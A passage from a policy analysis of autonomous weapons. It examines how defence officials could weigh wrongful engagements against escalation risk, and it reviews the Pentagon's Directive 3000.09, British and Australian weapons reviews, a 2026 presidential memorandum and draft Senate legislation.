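The Pentagon is under pressure to buy and approve such systems quickly. ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production* describes a request for about $50 billion to expand production, along with an order to find regulations that hinder adoption. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the department's budget request would cut funding for its operational test office by two-thirds. This pressure is a reason not to give control of the estimates to people whose programme depends on them, though it doesn't prove that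 anyone has distorted one.

A simple safeguard is to report the values of L for which the recommended rule is best. If the staff write that fully automatic fire is best only if a wrong engagement does less harm than losing a third of a ship, a minister can see the guess about L and disagree with it. The staff could also write down L before they know which rule it supports.

### Deciding without a trusted estimate

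Alternatively, a government could set a limit on wrong engagements that applies however well a rule performs on average. If it rejected any rule expected to cause more than one wrong engagement per 1,000 contacts, only human approval would qualify in the comparison. A limit of five per 1,000 would also allow supervision. The government still has to choose the limit, and it could lose ships if the limit is strict.

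Another worst-case method measures how much more each rule could lose than the best one. If L could be anywhere from 10 to 500, supervision loses at most 0.65 more per contact than the best rule, compared with up to 1.57 more for human approval and 7.28 more for full automation. Supervision is then the safest choice for a planner who can't say where in that range L lies. But if L could be as high as 1,000, human approval becomes the safest, so this method still depends on a guess about the top of the range.

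Hazard analysis starts from the accident, which for the frigate might be shooting down a crewed aircraft in peacetime. Analysts work backwards through what would have to go wrong, such as a dead transponder, a wrong label, a display that doesn't show height and an officer who fails to stop the shot. They then look for any single failure that could cause the accident and change the design so that at least two safeguards would have to fail. They can do much of this without knowing L.

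The Pentagon already requires such work. Its directive calls for safety design under Military Standard 882E, which ranks hazards by severity and probability and puts removing a hazard ahead of warning people about it. But the standard measures severity by deaths, injuries, environmental damage and financial loss. By those measures, shooting down a cheap drone would count as a minor accident even if it started a war. A navy could correct this by adding a category for accidents that might lead another state to use force.

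Staged fielding lets a navy learn before giving the machine full authority. The frigate's system could first run without permission to fire while the crew records what it would have done. It could then recommend shots for human approval, and later fire under supervision at incoming missiles only. It could gain further permissions if its record justified them.

The early stages find some errors better than others. Suppose engineers promise that the system would fire at only 0.5% of harmless contacts, and the navy stops the programme if the system selects four or more of the first 200 harmless contacts as targets. A system that performs as promised would fail this test about 2% of the time, but one that would fire at 2% of harmless contacts would still pass about 43% of the time. A peacetime patrol may meet no attacks, so the navy would learn almost nothing from the trial about missed threats.

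A recent Pentagon memorandum on defences against drones allows something similar. The department's announcement, carried by the St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, says officials should use interim, conditional or time-bound approvals when tests show a low or manageable risk. They must also treat delay as an operational risk and give written reasons for any refusal. Counting the risk of delay is sensible, since missed attacks belong in the comparison. The comparison would be fairer if officials also had to write down the risk of escalation.

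### What American reviewers have to check

Directive 3000.09 requires two senior reviews for some autonomous weapons, one before formal development and one before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second.

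Before development, reviewers must verify that the design lets commanders exercise appropriate human judgement, keeps engagements within the intended time and area, accounts for risks to non-targets and minimises failures. They also need a test plan and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they check test results, training, operator displays, security and the final legal review. They must also confirm that somebody will monitor the weapon for changes that could cause failures, and that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

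Escalation doesn't appear among the criteria. The directive does allow for a balance, because it defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. It leaves the reviewers to decide what is acceptable. Although the criteria don't require it, the reviewers could count another state's likely reaction among the consequences of an unintended engagement, and the working group that supports them includes the Joint Staff's strategy and plans directorate.

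Many of the systems most relevant to escalation never reach these reviewers. If the frigate were American, requiring human approval would make its weapon semi-autonomous, and semi-autonomous weapons need no senior review. Supervised defence of a crewed ship against sudden or massed attacks is also exempt. Of the three rules in the comparison, only full automation would need the senior officials' approval. The exempt weapons still go through ordinary testing and legal review, but the officials best placed to consider how another government would react may never see them.

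The directive doesn't apply to cyber capabilities, although cyberspace is one of the most likely settings for a machine-speed exchange. It also doesn't require senior review for some weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, which may include certain jammers. In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for any other weapon.

Officials and outside experts agree that the 2023 version did not add major restrictions. An official quoted by DoD ManTech called it "a clarification, not a major change". Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense that he thought its clearer procedure gave commanders and project managers a green light. The Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the process for any particular weapon, so it is hard to tell how strict the reviews are in practice.

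### Legal review in Britain and Australia

Britain reviews new weapons under Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Military lawyers at the Ministry of Defence's Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre carry out the reviews.

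Article 36 could be useful for delegated rules because it covers methods of warfare as well as weapons. A switch from human approval to automatic fire might need a review even if the ship's weapons stayed the same. But the review assesses legality, not the risk of escalation. The Tomahawk strike in Bosnia could easily have passed a legal review and still have alarmed the other side's leaders.

Australia described a wider arrangement to the UN expert group in 2019. Its "system of control" runs from legal review and design through testing and training to rules of engagement and evaluation after use. This is closer to the seven steps because it connects a weapon's approval to the orders for using it. Officers who write rules of engagement already consider political risk, so they could consider escalation at that stage too. It would be better to consider it earlier, while engineers can still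 change the weapon.

### An overdue revision

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update Directive 3000.09 and requires it to review the directive every year. As of 2 December 2026, no revised directive appears to be public.

The memorandum's main purpose is to speed up AI adoption. It also requires systems to be reliable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and take corrective action. This definition fits the last step of the assessment well, but the memorandum does not mention escalation.

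A revised policy could exist without the public knowing. The Pentagon approved new targeting doctrine in April without announcing it, and Bloomberg revealed the changes in June in a report carried by NDTV. According to the report, the doctrine says the speed of future warfare and opponents' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems". It also warns against relying on AI without human oversight and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them. Citing opponents' progress is a familiar competitive argument for speed. An assessment would also need to estimate the value of each second gained and the escalation it might provoke.

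Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona raises a related concern in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, arguing that taking humans out of decisions to kill makes it easier to go to war. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 directive as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that he is less worried about the revision because he trusts the armed forces to want reliable weapons. Reliability would reduce wrong engagements but not prevent inadvertent escalation.

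The Senate Armed Services Committee put its own rules into its draft of the annual defence bill, finished on 10 June. According to Liang, the draft would write the existing review process into law and require ways for humans to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control. It would also create a database of failures and near misses and ban the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Liang mentions no requirement to assess escalation. The House committee's version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon.

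Kelly's bill, parts of which went into the committee's text, sets stricter testing requirements. The director of operational testing would have to certify any weapon able to select and engage targets without human supervision. A red team would first try to defeat the weapon with jamming, false signals and broken communications, and engineers would have to retest it after any significant software update. The bill would not prohibit supervised systems that intercept incoming threats. It defines the use of force as kinetic, so a program that attacks computers would not count. It also would not require anyone to estimate how an opponent would respond.

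The Pentagon is expanding its autonomous forces. It plans for a new command to begin operating by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). In late November, House and Senate leaders were still negotiating the final defence bill, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and Greenberg Traurig, in *Defense Readout* (2026), expects Jack Reed to be in line to chair the Senate committee from January. Reed co-wrote the bill that the Senate text largely follows.
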